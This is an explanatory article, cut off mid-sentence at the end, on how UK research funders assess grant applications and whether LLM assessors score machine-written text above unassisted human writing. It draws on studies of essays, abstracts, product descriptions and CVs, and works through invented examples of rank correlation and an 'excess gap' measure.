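# Why LLM-based grant and application assessment may favour machine-written text over unassisted human writing

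## How grant applications are assessed and where a language model can take part

Research funders award much of their money by competition. Researchers write proposals, other researchers judge them, and the funder supports as many of the top-ranked ones as its budget allows. Some funders now want to know whether a large language model (LLM), a model trained to predict text, could do part of the judging. In some experiments, LLMs gave machine-written text higher scores than human writing that human reviewers thought equally good. If LLMs treat grant applications the same way, people who write without AI would be at a disadvantage, whatever the merit of their research. Whether anyone loses a grant as a result depends a good deal on where in the process the LLM is used.

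### From submission to decision

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the UK's main public research funder. It includes seven research councils, which fund academic work in different fields, and Innovate UK, which funds businesses. The councils differ in the details of how they assess applications, so the example here is an ordinary application to one of them, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC).

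Staff first check that an application meets the rules and falls within the scope of the call. According to the University of Leeds' guide for researchers, *After submission*, the funder can return or reject an application at this stage. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) lists such "office rejects" in *Board and panel outcomes* separately from applications that fail later. UKRI is also testing desk rejection, in which its staff turn applications down before any outside expert reads them.

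An application that passes goes to at least three experts. Each usually has 21 days to write a review and give a score from 1 to 6. UKRI defines a 6 as exceptional, a 4 as very good with minor weaknesses, and a 2 as not competitive enough. Reviewers judge the application against the published criteria and do not normally compare it with others, according to UKRI (2021). UKRI rejects a review if the reviewer used generative AI, even to correct spelling, because applications are confidential.

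If most of the reviews are unsupportive, the application goes no further. EPSRC calls this "review rejected" and gives the applicant no right to reply (*What happens after you submit your proposal*). The other applicants see their reviews and can respond to them.

A panel then compares the applications. Three of its members, called "introducers", read each application with its reviews and the reply, and each gives a preliminary score out of 10. Under EPSRC's *Panel Member Guidance* (2021), the panel considers applications in order of their average preliminary score, or their highest score where the three differ widely. EPSRC may also set a cut-off score below which the panel discusses an application in full only if an introducer asks. After the discussion, the panel agrees on an overall score, which determines the application's place in the ranking.

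Scores can be so close by this stage that a few tenths of a point may move an application several places. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preliminary scores in one 2023 ESRC call averaged 8.15, with a standard deviation of only 0.46.

The panel ranks the applications without knowing how many can be funded. A programme manager at EPSRC works that out afterwards from the funds available, and the panel chair agrees the cut-off. The process is slow. ESRC makes about half its decisions within five months of application and three quarters within six.

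The Natural Environment Research Council's *What happens after you submit your application* describes some schemes in which a panel does the first scoring itself and rejects the lowest scorers before applicants can reply. The council also uses partly random allocation in some cases.

### How an LLM scores a text

An LLM learns from a very large body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It uses these estimates both to write essays and to mark them, by continuing a text that a person supplies (the prompt). To get a score, the person includes in the prompt an instruction to act as a reviewer, a rubric (the written criteria and the scale) and the application. The model then produces a short review with a score.

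Thelwall and colleagues had six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, assess 2,267 applications to EPSRC and ESRC. UKRI required the use of open-weight models and kept the applications in a secure environment cut off from the internet. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it was an expert academic reviewer and gave it the criteria from UKRI's website and the six-point scale that human reviewers use. They asked for a written assessment and then a score, with fractions if necessary.

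The same prompt can produce different scores because each word a model generates depends partly on chance. The researchers therefore scored each application up to ten times per model, using two versions of the instructions and five slightly different wordings of the request, and averaged the scores. If four runs give a 4 and one gives a 5, the average is 4.2, and the application may be slightly better than one that gets a 4 every time.

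Averaging the scores from ten runs reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. If a model scores a certain style of writing slightly too high, all ten scores will tend to be too high, and so will their average.

### Comparing two rankings

An LLM's raw scores are hard to compare with human ones. In the first EPSRC call that Thelwall and colleagues examined, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82. Scores from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model and the best performer in the study, were higher and much closer together, averaging 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. A funder that only wants a ranking can accept this, since it needs only the order of the scores.

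Researchers therefore compare the two orders by rank correlation, which runs from -1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The usual version is Spearman's rho. For each application, take the difference between its two ranks and square it, then add up the squares. With n applications and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Here is an invented example with five applications.

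| Application | Reviewers' average | Reviewers' rank | LLM's average | LLM's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 1 | 4.9 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4.8 | 2 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4.4 | 3 | 4.6 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 3.9 | 4 | 4.7 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 3.1 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 |

The squares add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. If there is money for two projects, the reviewers and the LLM both pick A and B.

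Now suppose that D is the only machine-written application of the five, and that the LLM gives it an extra 0.4 for its wording. D's score rises from 4.7 to 5.1, which moves it into first place, ahead of B and then A. The squared rank differences now add up to 14, and rho falls to 0.3. Under the LLM's ranking, D and B would be funded and A would lose its grant. Adding 0.4 to all five scores would have left the ranking unchanged.

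But the funder could not tell from the figure of 0.3 what had gone wrong, because a model that was poor at judging research could produce the same number. To find out whether wording is to blame, the funder would need to compare how the LLM and human reviewers treat machine-written and human text.

### Four jobs for an LLM

UKRI's Metascience Unit, which studies how research funding works, has funded a project of about £200,000 to try LLMs in four roles. *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, an announcement from the Open University's Knowledge Media Institute, lists these roles as triage, third reviewer, "meta-reviewer" and specialist scorer of single criteria. The roles carry quite different risks for an applicant.

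In triage, an LLM sorts applications early, and those it rates weakest go no further. An error here can end an application, perhaps without anyone noticing. According to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026), CRANE, a network of academics, used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before a human had read them. After a backlash, CRANE agreed to redo the review (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026).

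The grants were small, at most £50,000 each according to CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that small grants might be one of the exceptional cases where a funder could accept an AI decision on its own, because expert time costs too much relative to the award. The reaction to CRANE suggests that applicants may disagree. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" is more cautious. It uses LLMs to pick out applications that are unlikely to succeed, and people then quickly check these, so an application is wrongly rejected at this stage only if a person also misses the mistake.

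Suppose an LLM is added as a third reviewer alongside two humans. Its review determines the majority only if the humans disagree about whether to support the application. Under EPSRC's rule, an unsupportive review from the LLM would then end the application before the panel stage.

The meta-reviewer summarises the reviews for the panel. A bad summary might omit a strength or exaggerate an objection, and so lower the application some places in the ranking. It is unlikely to cause a rejection by itself as long as panel members still read the original reviews. If they stop reading them, a bad summary matters more, and an applicant who has already replied to the reviews has no chance to correct it. The applicant's own prose probably matters least in this role, since the LLM works mainly from what the reviewers wrote.

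In the last role, separate LLM "agents" score different criteria, such as originality and methodological rigour. The effect of an error depends on how the funder uses the marks. EPSRC tells its introducers not to average their marks for the separate criteria into an overall score, because the criteria do not carry equal weight. One mistaken mark would rule out an application only if the funder set a minimum for that criterion or used the marks for triage.

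### Why funders are interested

The main reason is the growing number of applications. UKRI assessed 30,550 applications in 2024-25, up from 15,436 in 2017-18, according to UKRI (2025). Awards rose only from 5,522 to 5,667, so the award rate fell from 36% to 19%. These totals cover much more than academic research, with Innovate UK alone accounting for 53% of applications in 2024-25. UKRI also aims to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, which is hard to do with more applications and the same pool of reviewers.

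It is difficult to say how much of the growth comes from AI. Most of the period since 2017-18 came before ChatGPT's release in 2022, so AI cannot explain all of the growth at UKRI. The best evidence for a recent surge is a count across 12 funders in six countries by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funding systems work. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* puts the rise in applications at 17% between 2022 and 2024 and at 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies a rise of roughly a third between 2024 and 2025. The increases ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

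Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of RoRI, who made the count, think that AI played a significant part. An AI system can now draft a full application from a researcher's published work and the funder's criteria much faster than before. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) notes that they also accept that nobody can yet pinpoint the link. The timing fits AI, but it would also fit a squeeze on research budgets in the same years.

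*The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the UK has fewer funding opportunities in some areas and that researchers and universities there are under more pressure to win particular grants. That pressure could increase the number of applications even if nobody used AI to write them.

UKRI's newest figures show the effect of funding more directly. UKRI's *Statistical Publication* uses a revised counting method, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. It puts the award rate at 27% in 2023-24 and 19% in 2025-26. The number of applications assessed also fell over those two years, from 28,177 to 19,082, so a rise in applications cannot explain the lower rate. Awards fell faster, from 7,606 to 3,567. UKRI links this to budget decisions, including a move to commit less money up front, and to the end of a government spending cycle. Had UKRI made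 as many awards in 2025-26 as in 2023-24, the rate would have risen to about 40%. In the years up to 2024-25, by contrast, applications doubled while the number of awards was roughly the same at the end of the period as at the start.

In the RoRI figures, only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. Whatever the cause, when nearly all applications pass the threshold, small differences in score decide which ones are funded, so even a small bonus for style from an LLM assessor could change the outcome.

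## What it means for an assessor to favour machine-written text

A funder that tries out an LLM assessor may find that machine-written applications score higher on average than those people wrote themselves. "Machine-written" here means that an LLM produced most of the wording, whoever had the idea. The higher average alone doesn't show that the LLM treats anyone unfairly, because it has at least five possible explanations, some of which involve no unfairness.

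### Five explanations for a higher average

The machine-written applications may simply be better. Human readers sometimes prefer machine-written text too. In an experiment reported in *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), research assistants chose between scientific papers based on their abstracts, without knowing who had written the abstracts. They picked the paper with an abstract by GPT-4 over the one with the original abstract 61% of the time.

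The LLM may also be lenient towards all applicants. All six models that Thelwall and colleagues tested gave higher average scores than the human reviewers in all four UKRI calls. General leniency doesn't change the ranking, but it can mislead a funder that compares LLM scores with human scores. If people scored the applications from five years ago and an LLM scores this year's, many of them machine-written, the new ones will look better even if their quality hasn't changed.

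Machine-text preference is a tendency to score machine-written text above human writing of equal merit, which should worry people who write without AI.

Self-preference is the narrower case in which a model favours its own output, or that of its model family. The distinction matters mostly to applicants who use AI. If all LLMs favour much the same prose, these applicants could use any chatbot, but with self-preference they would have to guess which model the funder runs. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data of Laurito and colleagues, in which five models judged texts that the same five models had written. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Yet the models chose their own texts only about 2 percentage points more often than the rest of the data would predict,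 which could easily be chance. The test would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the answer.

Other researchers find self-preference, though much of it may be something else. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) distinguishes "recognized merit", where a model prefers its own answer and that answer is better, from "unearned credit", where it prefers its own answer even though it is worse. The paper then measures how often the same model preferred an equally bad answer from a different model. That baseline accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference, which therefore seems to have come mostly from the models' uncertainty about which answer was right.

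The last possibility is that the LLM faithfully applies its user's rubric, and the rubric rewards form over substance. The scoring prompt in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists "excellent structure, fluent language" at the top of the clarity scale and makes clarity one of five equally weighted criteria. A text that gains two points out of ten on clarity therefore gains 0.4 overall, even if its content stays the same.

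### The excess gap

To separate machine-text preference from better quality, a funder can have human reviewers score the same texts and see how much larger the LLM's gap is than theirs:

excess gap = (LLM's average for machine-written texts − LLM's average for human texts) − (reviewers' average for machine-written texts − reviewers' average for human texts).

Here is an invented example.

| | Machine-written texts | Human texts | Gap |
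|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Human reviewers | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |

The reviewers also score the machine-written texts higher, by 0.3 points, so that much of the LLM's 0.8-point gap counts as quality. The remaining 0.5 is the excess gap. General leniency doesn't affect it, since adding half a point to every LLM score leaves the LLM's gap at 0.8. A rubric that rewards form doesn't affect it either, provided the reviewers and the LLM apply the rubric in the same way, because it widens both gaps equally. The rubric could therefore still favour machine-written text when the excess gap is zero. The excess gap does include self-preference, and to remove it the funder would need texts from several models, including some unrelated to the assessor.

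Laurito and colleagues applied the same logic to choices instead of scores. LLMs chose the papers with GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time, 17 percentage points more often than the research assistants did. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly measured self-preference by subtracting a "gold" judge's preference from that of the model under test.

The same excess gap can arise in different ways. In the example, the LLM agrees with the reviewers about the human texts and overrates the machine-written ones, but an LLM may also underrate human work. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that an LLM scored teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and LLM-written feedback higher. If the LLM in the example had given the machine-written texts 4.1 and the human texts 3.3, the excess gap would still be 0.5 and the ranking would be the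 same, but the average human text would now fail a fixed pass mark of 3.5.

A bigger problem is that LLMs tend to squeeze their scores into a narrow range, as Gemma did in the first EPSRC call. Suppose that when reviewers score two texts one point apart, the LLM scores them only 0.4 apart. The 0.3 of extra quality then adds just 0.12 to the LLM's gap. If the LLM also gives machine-written text a bonus of 0.2, its gap is 0.32 and the excess gap is only 0.02. Yet among scores as tightly packed as Gemma's, a bonus of 0.2 is about two thirds of a standard deviation and could move an application a long way.

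A regression can deal with this by estimating the squeeze separately:

LLM's score = a + b × (reviewers' score) + p × (1 if the text is machine-written, 0 if not).

Here a represents leniency, b is the squeeze (0.4 in the last example) and p is the machine-text preference (0.2). This simplifies a formula that Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) use for self-preference in *Play Favorites*. Theirs has separate terms for a model's own output and its family's. With nine LLMs and more than 5,000 texts, they found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly favoured their own work, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. They suggest that the method would also work for other biases, given a comparison group and a reference score.

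No formula can recover how much higher an assessor would have scored a text if the scale had gone further. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM gave every machine-written story full marks on originality and other criteria, so the gap between its scores for machine-written and human-written stories may understate its preference.

### Human reviewers as the standard

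The excess gap counts as a bias of the LLM only if the human reviewers are the better judges, and they may be biased too. Suppose the machine-written texts are truly better by q, the LLM favours them by a further m, and the reviewers favour human writing by h. The LLM's gap is q + m and the reviewers' gap is q − h. The difference is m + h, so the excess gap includes the reviewers' bias as well as the LLM's. If h were 0.2 in the first example, the LLM's own bias would be 0.3, not 0.5.

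Authorship labels can change how both people and LLMs score a text. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed literary passages to 556 people and 13 AI models, and both groups rated a passage lower when it was labelled as AI-written. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that models scored the same material about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model". A fair comparison therefore has to hide authorship from all assessors, and even that may not be enough, because experienced readers can often guess it.

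*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper on AI in global health, reports that human evaluators' odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as great for human-written answers. The AI judges favoured answers from their own model families much less, with odds ratios between 0.79 and 1.66. These figures make it harder to treat human judgement as neutral. They don't show that the AI judges were fair to people, since a model could show no preference for its own family and still prefer machine text in general.

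There is also no agreed standard of proposal quality to check the reviewers against. Thelwall and colleagues point out that experts often disagree sharply, that a score may depend on the reviewer's school of thought, and that reviewers tend to be harsher on subjects they know well. A project's later success isn't a reliable standard either, since a good idea for a vaccine can fail because of side effects nobody could have predicted.

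Thelwall and colleagues still take the reviewers' average as the best approximation available, mainly because, in their view, experts have specialist knowledge and LLMs are "clever pattern matchers". Someone who rejects that argument can still use the excess gap to estimate how much machine-written applications would gain, relative to the others, if the funder replaced its reviewers with the LLM. That change would affect applicants whichever assessor was right. Calling the gap a bias requires the further assumption that the reviewers' average is the better approximation.

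### How much of the text the machine wrote

Experiments usually compare human-written texts with texts written entirely by an LLM. Many real applications probably fall somewhere in between.

| Use of AI | Who produces the wording | Who produces the content |
|---|---|---|
| None | The applicant | The applicant |
| Grammar correction | The applicant, apart from small fixes | The applicant |
| Translation | The LLM, following the applicant's text | The applicant |
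| Polishing | Both | Mostly the applicant |
| Drafting | The LLM, working from notes or a summary | Both |
| Autonomous writing | The LLM | The LLM |

Applications that an LLM drafted or translated count as machine-written, since the LLM supplied the English wording. Polished applications are harder to classify, because an applicant who accepts a few suggestions has still written the text, but one who lets the LLM rewrite every paragraph probably hasn't. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that funders increasingly let applicants use AI for brainstorming, structuring and language editing. Brainstorming doesn't fit this classification, because it can change the content while the applicant still writes the wording.

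The human texts in an experiment may not be strictly unassisted. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues compared one-page research plans by scientists with plans by three LLMs. They first used ChatGPT to correct typos and grammar in the scientists' plans with as few changes as possible. The LLM assessors are therefore unlikely to have marked the human plans down for spelling. The corrections may also have made the two groups a little more alike, so the gap could be larger for untouched human writing.

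### Hard cases

Two write-ups of the same idea can differ in merit, so testing an assessor on them still requires human scores. Liu and colleagues gave every writer the same title, background and goal, but each writer then chose the methods and the timetable, and one plan could easily be better than another. Laurito and colleagues kept the content closer to constant in their product experiment. They had GPT-4 reduce each human description to a list of features, and the models wrote new descriptions from the list.

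Suppose a non-native speaker uses AI to translate her application into English. The text is machine-written, but the ideas and arguments are her own. If it scores higher than a version she wrote in English herself, this might be because it is easier to read or because the LLM favours its style. Comparing it with a professional translator's version of the same text would help distinguish these explanations. She may have the most to lose if she writes in English without help. Laurito and colleagues think part of the LLMs' preference for machine-written text is likely a penalty for signs of marginalised social identities in human prose, though they did not test this.

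An application written by a human grant consultant counts as unassisted here, however polished it is. It is also a useful control for polish. If an LLM scores it as highly as a machine-written application of equal merit, the LLM is rewarding polish, which people with money could buy long before ChatGPT. If the machine-written application scores higher, polish can't be the whole explanation. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, suggested using expert-written texts for this reason. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that their product descriptions and abstracts were already mostly written by experts.

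An application that presents a machine's idea in a person's own prose is not machine-written, so a preference for machine wording shouldn't help it. But an LLM assessor might still like the kind of idea that LLMs tend to have. Chae and colleagues had ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200, with no writing involved. A simple classifier correctly identified which model had made the picks about half the time, against 10% by chance, so a model's choices can be recognisable without its prose. The models did not favour their own picks once the researchers had adjusted for the quality of the picks and the strictness of each judge, and had excluded two models that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. The experiment did not test whether models would favour machine-made picks over a person's.

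### Whether better prose counts as merit

A machine-written application may be clearer, and the funder may have published clarity as a criterion. Yu argues that an LLM's preference may then reflect efficient communication rather than prejudice. This argument has some merit, because a reviewer who can follow a plan can judge it better, and a muddled description of a method is sometimes a sign of a muddled method. In the 2024 preprint of *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues similarly concede that the style of an abstract is a fair sample of the style of the paper.

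Kulveit and colleagues reply that how effective prose is depends on who reads it. If human readers don't find the machine's version better, then calling it more effective just means it works better on LLMs, which is the problem they set out to study. They also object to treating style as evidence about the thing described. A grant pays for the research, and an LLM can make a weak plan read as smoothly as a strong one. As more applicants use AI, good prose should become a weaker sign that an applicant has thought the project through.

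It also depends on what the funder means by clarity. EPSRC's criteria include, where applicable, "a clear and transparent methodology", which concerns the method more than the prose. Four experienced EPSRC reviewers consulted by Thorne and colleagues praised clear organisation, named references and examples, and complained about unexplained acronyms. When the researchers planted flaws in six real EPSRC proposals, their LLM reviewers largely missed those that damaged clarity. The sample was tiny and the main model fairly small, but the result suggests that an LLM's high mark for clarity may not reflect what reviewers mean by the word.

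Clarity's weight in the rubric limits how much of the excess gap it can explain. In the rubric that Liu and colleagues used, clarity and structure make up a quarter of the total. An LLM that overrated machine-written plans by a full point only on clarity would produce an excess gap of 0.25. To produce a gap of 0.5, it would have to overrate them by two points on clarity or give them extra credit on other criteria as well. If the methods are the same, extra credit for them is hard to defend as a reward for clear writing.

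So Yu's argument works best for the part of the gap that human readers share, which is 0.3 in the invented example. For the remaining 0.5, a defender would have to show that the LLM detects something in the text that the reviewers miss. That is possible, but the published criterion doesn't establish it. Even the 0.3 may be unfair, because an applicant who can't or won't use AI is at a disadvantage to one who does. Correcting the LLM's scores wouldn't remove that part of the gap. The funder would have to give clarity less weight or help more applicants to write clearly.

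## Evidence from essays, CVs and other short texts

Many studies of essays have no human scores for the machine-written ones, so they can report only a raw gap, not an excess gap. The machine-written essays score higher, but they may be better essays. Studies of product descriptions, CVs and scientific papers more often include human judges, though usually only a few.

### Essays

Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023), in *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, compared 15,437 human essays with 3,023 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same topics. They trained seven scoring models on human essays marked by experts, then used each model to score both groups. Two small, early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, scored the GPT essays 10% to 15% higher on average than the human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, BERT gave GPT-3.5's essays about 0.78 and the human ones 0.68. The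 older types of scoring model scored the human essays higher. One, which uses word categories and simple measures such as sentence length, gave the GPT essays about 0.65 and the human ones 0.72.

BERT and RoBERTa came closest to the experts' marks on human essays, but their accuracy on the GPT essays is unknown because no human marked those. A model trained on one kind of essay can be inaccurate on another. The study therefore measured a difference in scores without establishing how much of it reflected essay quality. The results are also weak evidence about the LLM assessors that funders are trying out, which follow a written prompt and have not been trained on marked applications.

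*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,375 student essays, about either car-free cities or the US electoral college, with the same number written by GPT-5-mini on the same topics. GPT-5 scored each essay three times using a rubric, which is closer to a funder's set-up. On a six-point scale for overall quality, the students' essays averaged 2.69 and GPT-5-mini's averaged 4.34.

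The researchers also had GPT-5-mini revise every student essay. When they asked it only to improve the essays, the average score rose to 4.55, higher than for the essays it had written from scratch. Length can't explain this, since the revised versions were about 10% shorter than the originals. When they let it rewrite the essays in its own way, the average reached 4.74.

Inoshita and colleagues treat these increases as gains in quality. Some of the gain is probably real, because the weaker student essays had grammatical errors and disjointed paragraphs. But the scores would also rise if GPT-5 favoured GPT-5-mini's prose regardless of quality. Self-preference could also play a part, because OpenAI makes both models. Without human scores, this very large gap is another raw one, and nobody can tell how much of it reflects better writing.

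AI revision also removed most of the differences in cohesion between students' essays. Before revision, the least cohesive third of the essays averaged 2.09 on a five-point scale, and the most cohesive third averaged 3.49. After the simple request for improvement, the two groups averaged 4.07 and 4.12. A typical student from the top third who wrote without help would therefore have scored lower for cohesion than a typical student from the bottom third who used AI.

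Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten LLMs write 2,000 essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Professional GRE raters, who did not know that any of the essays were machine-written, scored them from 0 to 6, as did e-rater, the test's automated scoring engine. GPT-4o's essays averaged 4.67 from the raters and 5.32 from e-rater. All ten models averaged higher scores from e-rater than from the raters. The gap was largest for the weakest model, an early version of Llama, whose essays averaged 1.82 from the raters and 4.04 from e-rater.

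According to Zhong and colleagues, e-rater agrees well with human raters on human essays, so the extra 0.65 for GPT-4o is roughly an excess gap. However, e-rater isn't an LLM, and its measures include grammatical errors, word length, and the number and length of an essay's parts. The machine-written essays had very few language errors, but the researchers thought they had little depth. An automated assessor can apparently overrate machine-written text just by rewarding surface features that are a better guide to quality in human essays than in machine-written ones.

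### Penalties for informal, non-native and ungrammatical prose

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether LLMs underrate some kinds of human writing. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, trying to keep its content the same: with grammatical errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the versions out of 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, style or informality. Both models still penalised all three kinds of rewrite in the essays.

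| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama | Points lost with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the same kinds of change lowered scores little or not at all. The only statistically significant penalty there was 0.40 points, which Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

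No human graded the rewritten essays for comparison, but the models were told to ignore style, so they should have deducted nothing if the content was the same. It is harder to be sure that the content was the same for essays than for mathematics, because an argument may lose some precision when it is put into slang, while a correct solution to an equation stays correct. The informal versions were also extreme (one of the mathematical answers includes "u gotta" and "boom"), and few grant applicants write like that. The penalty for non-native phrasing is more relevant to funders, since many researchers write in a second language.

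Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open-weight LLMs mark nearly 40,000 human-written essays from three collections that human raters had already marked. On average, every model gave lower marks than the human raters in every collection, with both a short and a detailed prompt. Llama 3.1 70B came closest. On essays by US school students, its marks were only 0.05 points below the human raters' on a six-point scale when it had the full rubric. On essays by English learners, which the models marked out of 5 on six separate traits, its marks were 0.66 points below with the short prompt and 0.83 below with the detailed one.

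The models were especially harsh on grammar and the conventions of written English. Some of the difference may be because the human raters made allowances for learners that the prompts didn't mention.

Neither study included machine-written essays, so neither measured whether LLMs prefer them. Their results suggest one way such a preference could arise. If an LLM deducts more for bad grammar than people do, it favours text with hardly any errors, which is what LLMs usually produce. The advantage would probably be small over a careful native speaker and larger over someone who writes in a second language without help.

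Some LLM graders are more generous than humans, including the models that Thelwall and colleagues tested on UKRI applications. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave handwritten university exams an average of 0.68 marks more than a human grader did, even though it had three rubric files to follow. The two sets of total marks still correlated at 0.97. Whether an LLM is harsh or generous seems to depend on the model, the rubric and the kind of text, so a funder can't simply apply a correction from another study.

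### Product descriptions, abstracts and film summaries

Laurito and colleagues tested how LLMs and people choose between human and machine-written texts, using 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each paper, an LLM read the full text without its abstract and wrote a new abstract of roughly the same length. Five LLMs then saw pairs of items, one described by the human text and the other by the machine-written text, and recommended one item from each pair. The table shows how often the LLMs and the people chose the item with the machine-written text.

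| Machine-written text | LLMs | People | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Papers, by GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Films, by GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Papers, by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films, by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

Laurito and colleagues found that the preference for machine-written text varied considerably. It was very large for products and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures come from only 13 people, with six for each kind of text, and the researchers call this part of the work preliminary.

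The result for product descriptions is the most convincing evidence of bias, because people usually chose the human description while LLMs usually chose the machine's. With GPT-4's abstracts, which are closer to grant applications, both people and LLMs leaned towards the machine's version. The LLMs might share people's preference but apply it more consistently. Someone who finds one abstract slightly better but often changes their mind may choose it 61% of the time, while a steadier judge with the same opinion may choose it 78% of the time. The 17-point difference for abstracts is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it appears.

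Choice rates don't measure how large a preference is in points. An LLM that always finds one text very slightly better will choose it every time, even if it would score the two only a tenth of a point apart.

Some models also tended to choose whichever text came first, which could hide part of their preference for machine-written text. GPT-4 did this in 73% of its film comparisons. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so the tendency didn't favour either kind of author, but it pushed the results towards 50%. In their example, a model that chooses the first text 80% of the time regardless of who wrote it, and the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, would have a measured preference of only 58%.

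### CVs

Funders may soon face a situation like the one in hiring, where employers use LLMs to screen CVs and applicants use them to write CVs. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 CVs that job seekers had written before LLMs came into wide use. They removed the summary at the top of each CV and had nine LLMs write new ones from the rest of the document, so that the human and LLM summaries described the same person with the same qualifications. Each LLM then chose the stronger of its own summary and the human one, shown in random order.

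Xu and colleagues scored a model's preference as the share of pairs in which it chose its own summary, minus the share in which it chose the human one. A score of 0% means no preference, and 82% means the model chose its own summary in 91 of 100 pairs. Eight of the nine models scored between 26% and 98%.

The researchers then adjusted for differences in length, tone, sentence structure and similarity to the rest of the CV. Five of the larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, still had preferences of 67% to 82% for their own text. The preference was weaker in small models, at 28% for Mistral 7B and 12% for Llama 3.2 3B. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, showed no significant preference.

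Tone and sentence structure are only rough indicators of quality, so Xu and colleagues also had 18 people judge pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries, even when these people thought the human-written one was better. The panel was small, with only three people for each comparison, but better writing alone can't easily explain why the models disagreed with the panel.

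Xu and colleagues call the tendency self-preference, but much of it may be a preference for machine-written text in general. The models did not consistently favour their own summaries over those of other LLMs. After the adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12% over GPT-4o's and by 15.5% over Llama's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference either way. When the researchers used the human judgements as the standard of quality, none of the three models showed statistically significant self-preference over other LLMs. The experiment never had a model choose between a human summary and one by a different LLM, which would have been the most direct test of whether models prefer their own text or machine-written text in general.

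The preference also appeared when an LLM only revised the human summary for clarity. It was generally weaker than for summaries an LLM wrote from scratch, but still exceeded 90% for some models. An applicant who has an LLM polish their own draft might therefore get much of the same advantage as one who has the LLM write everything.

To estimate the effect on shortlists, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds for each. In each round, they entered five candidates twice, once with the human summary and once with the LLM's. The LLM that had written the new summaries then picked four of the ten CVs. With no preference, it would have picked two of each kind on average, but CVs with the LLM's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such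 as agriculture.

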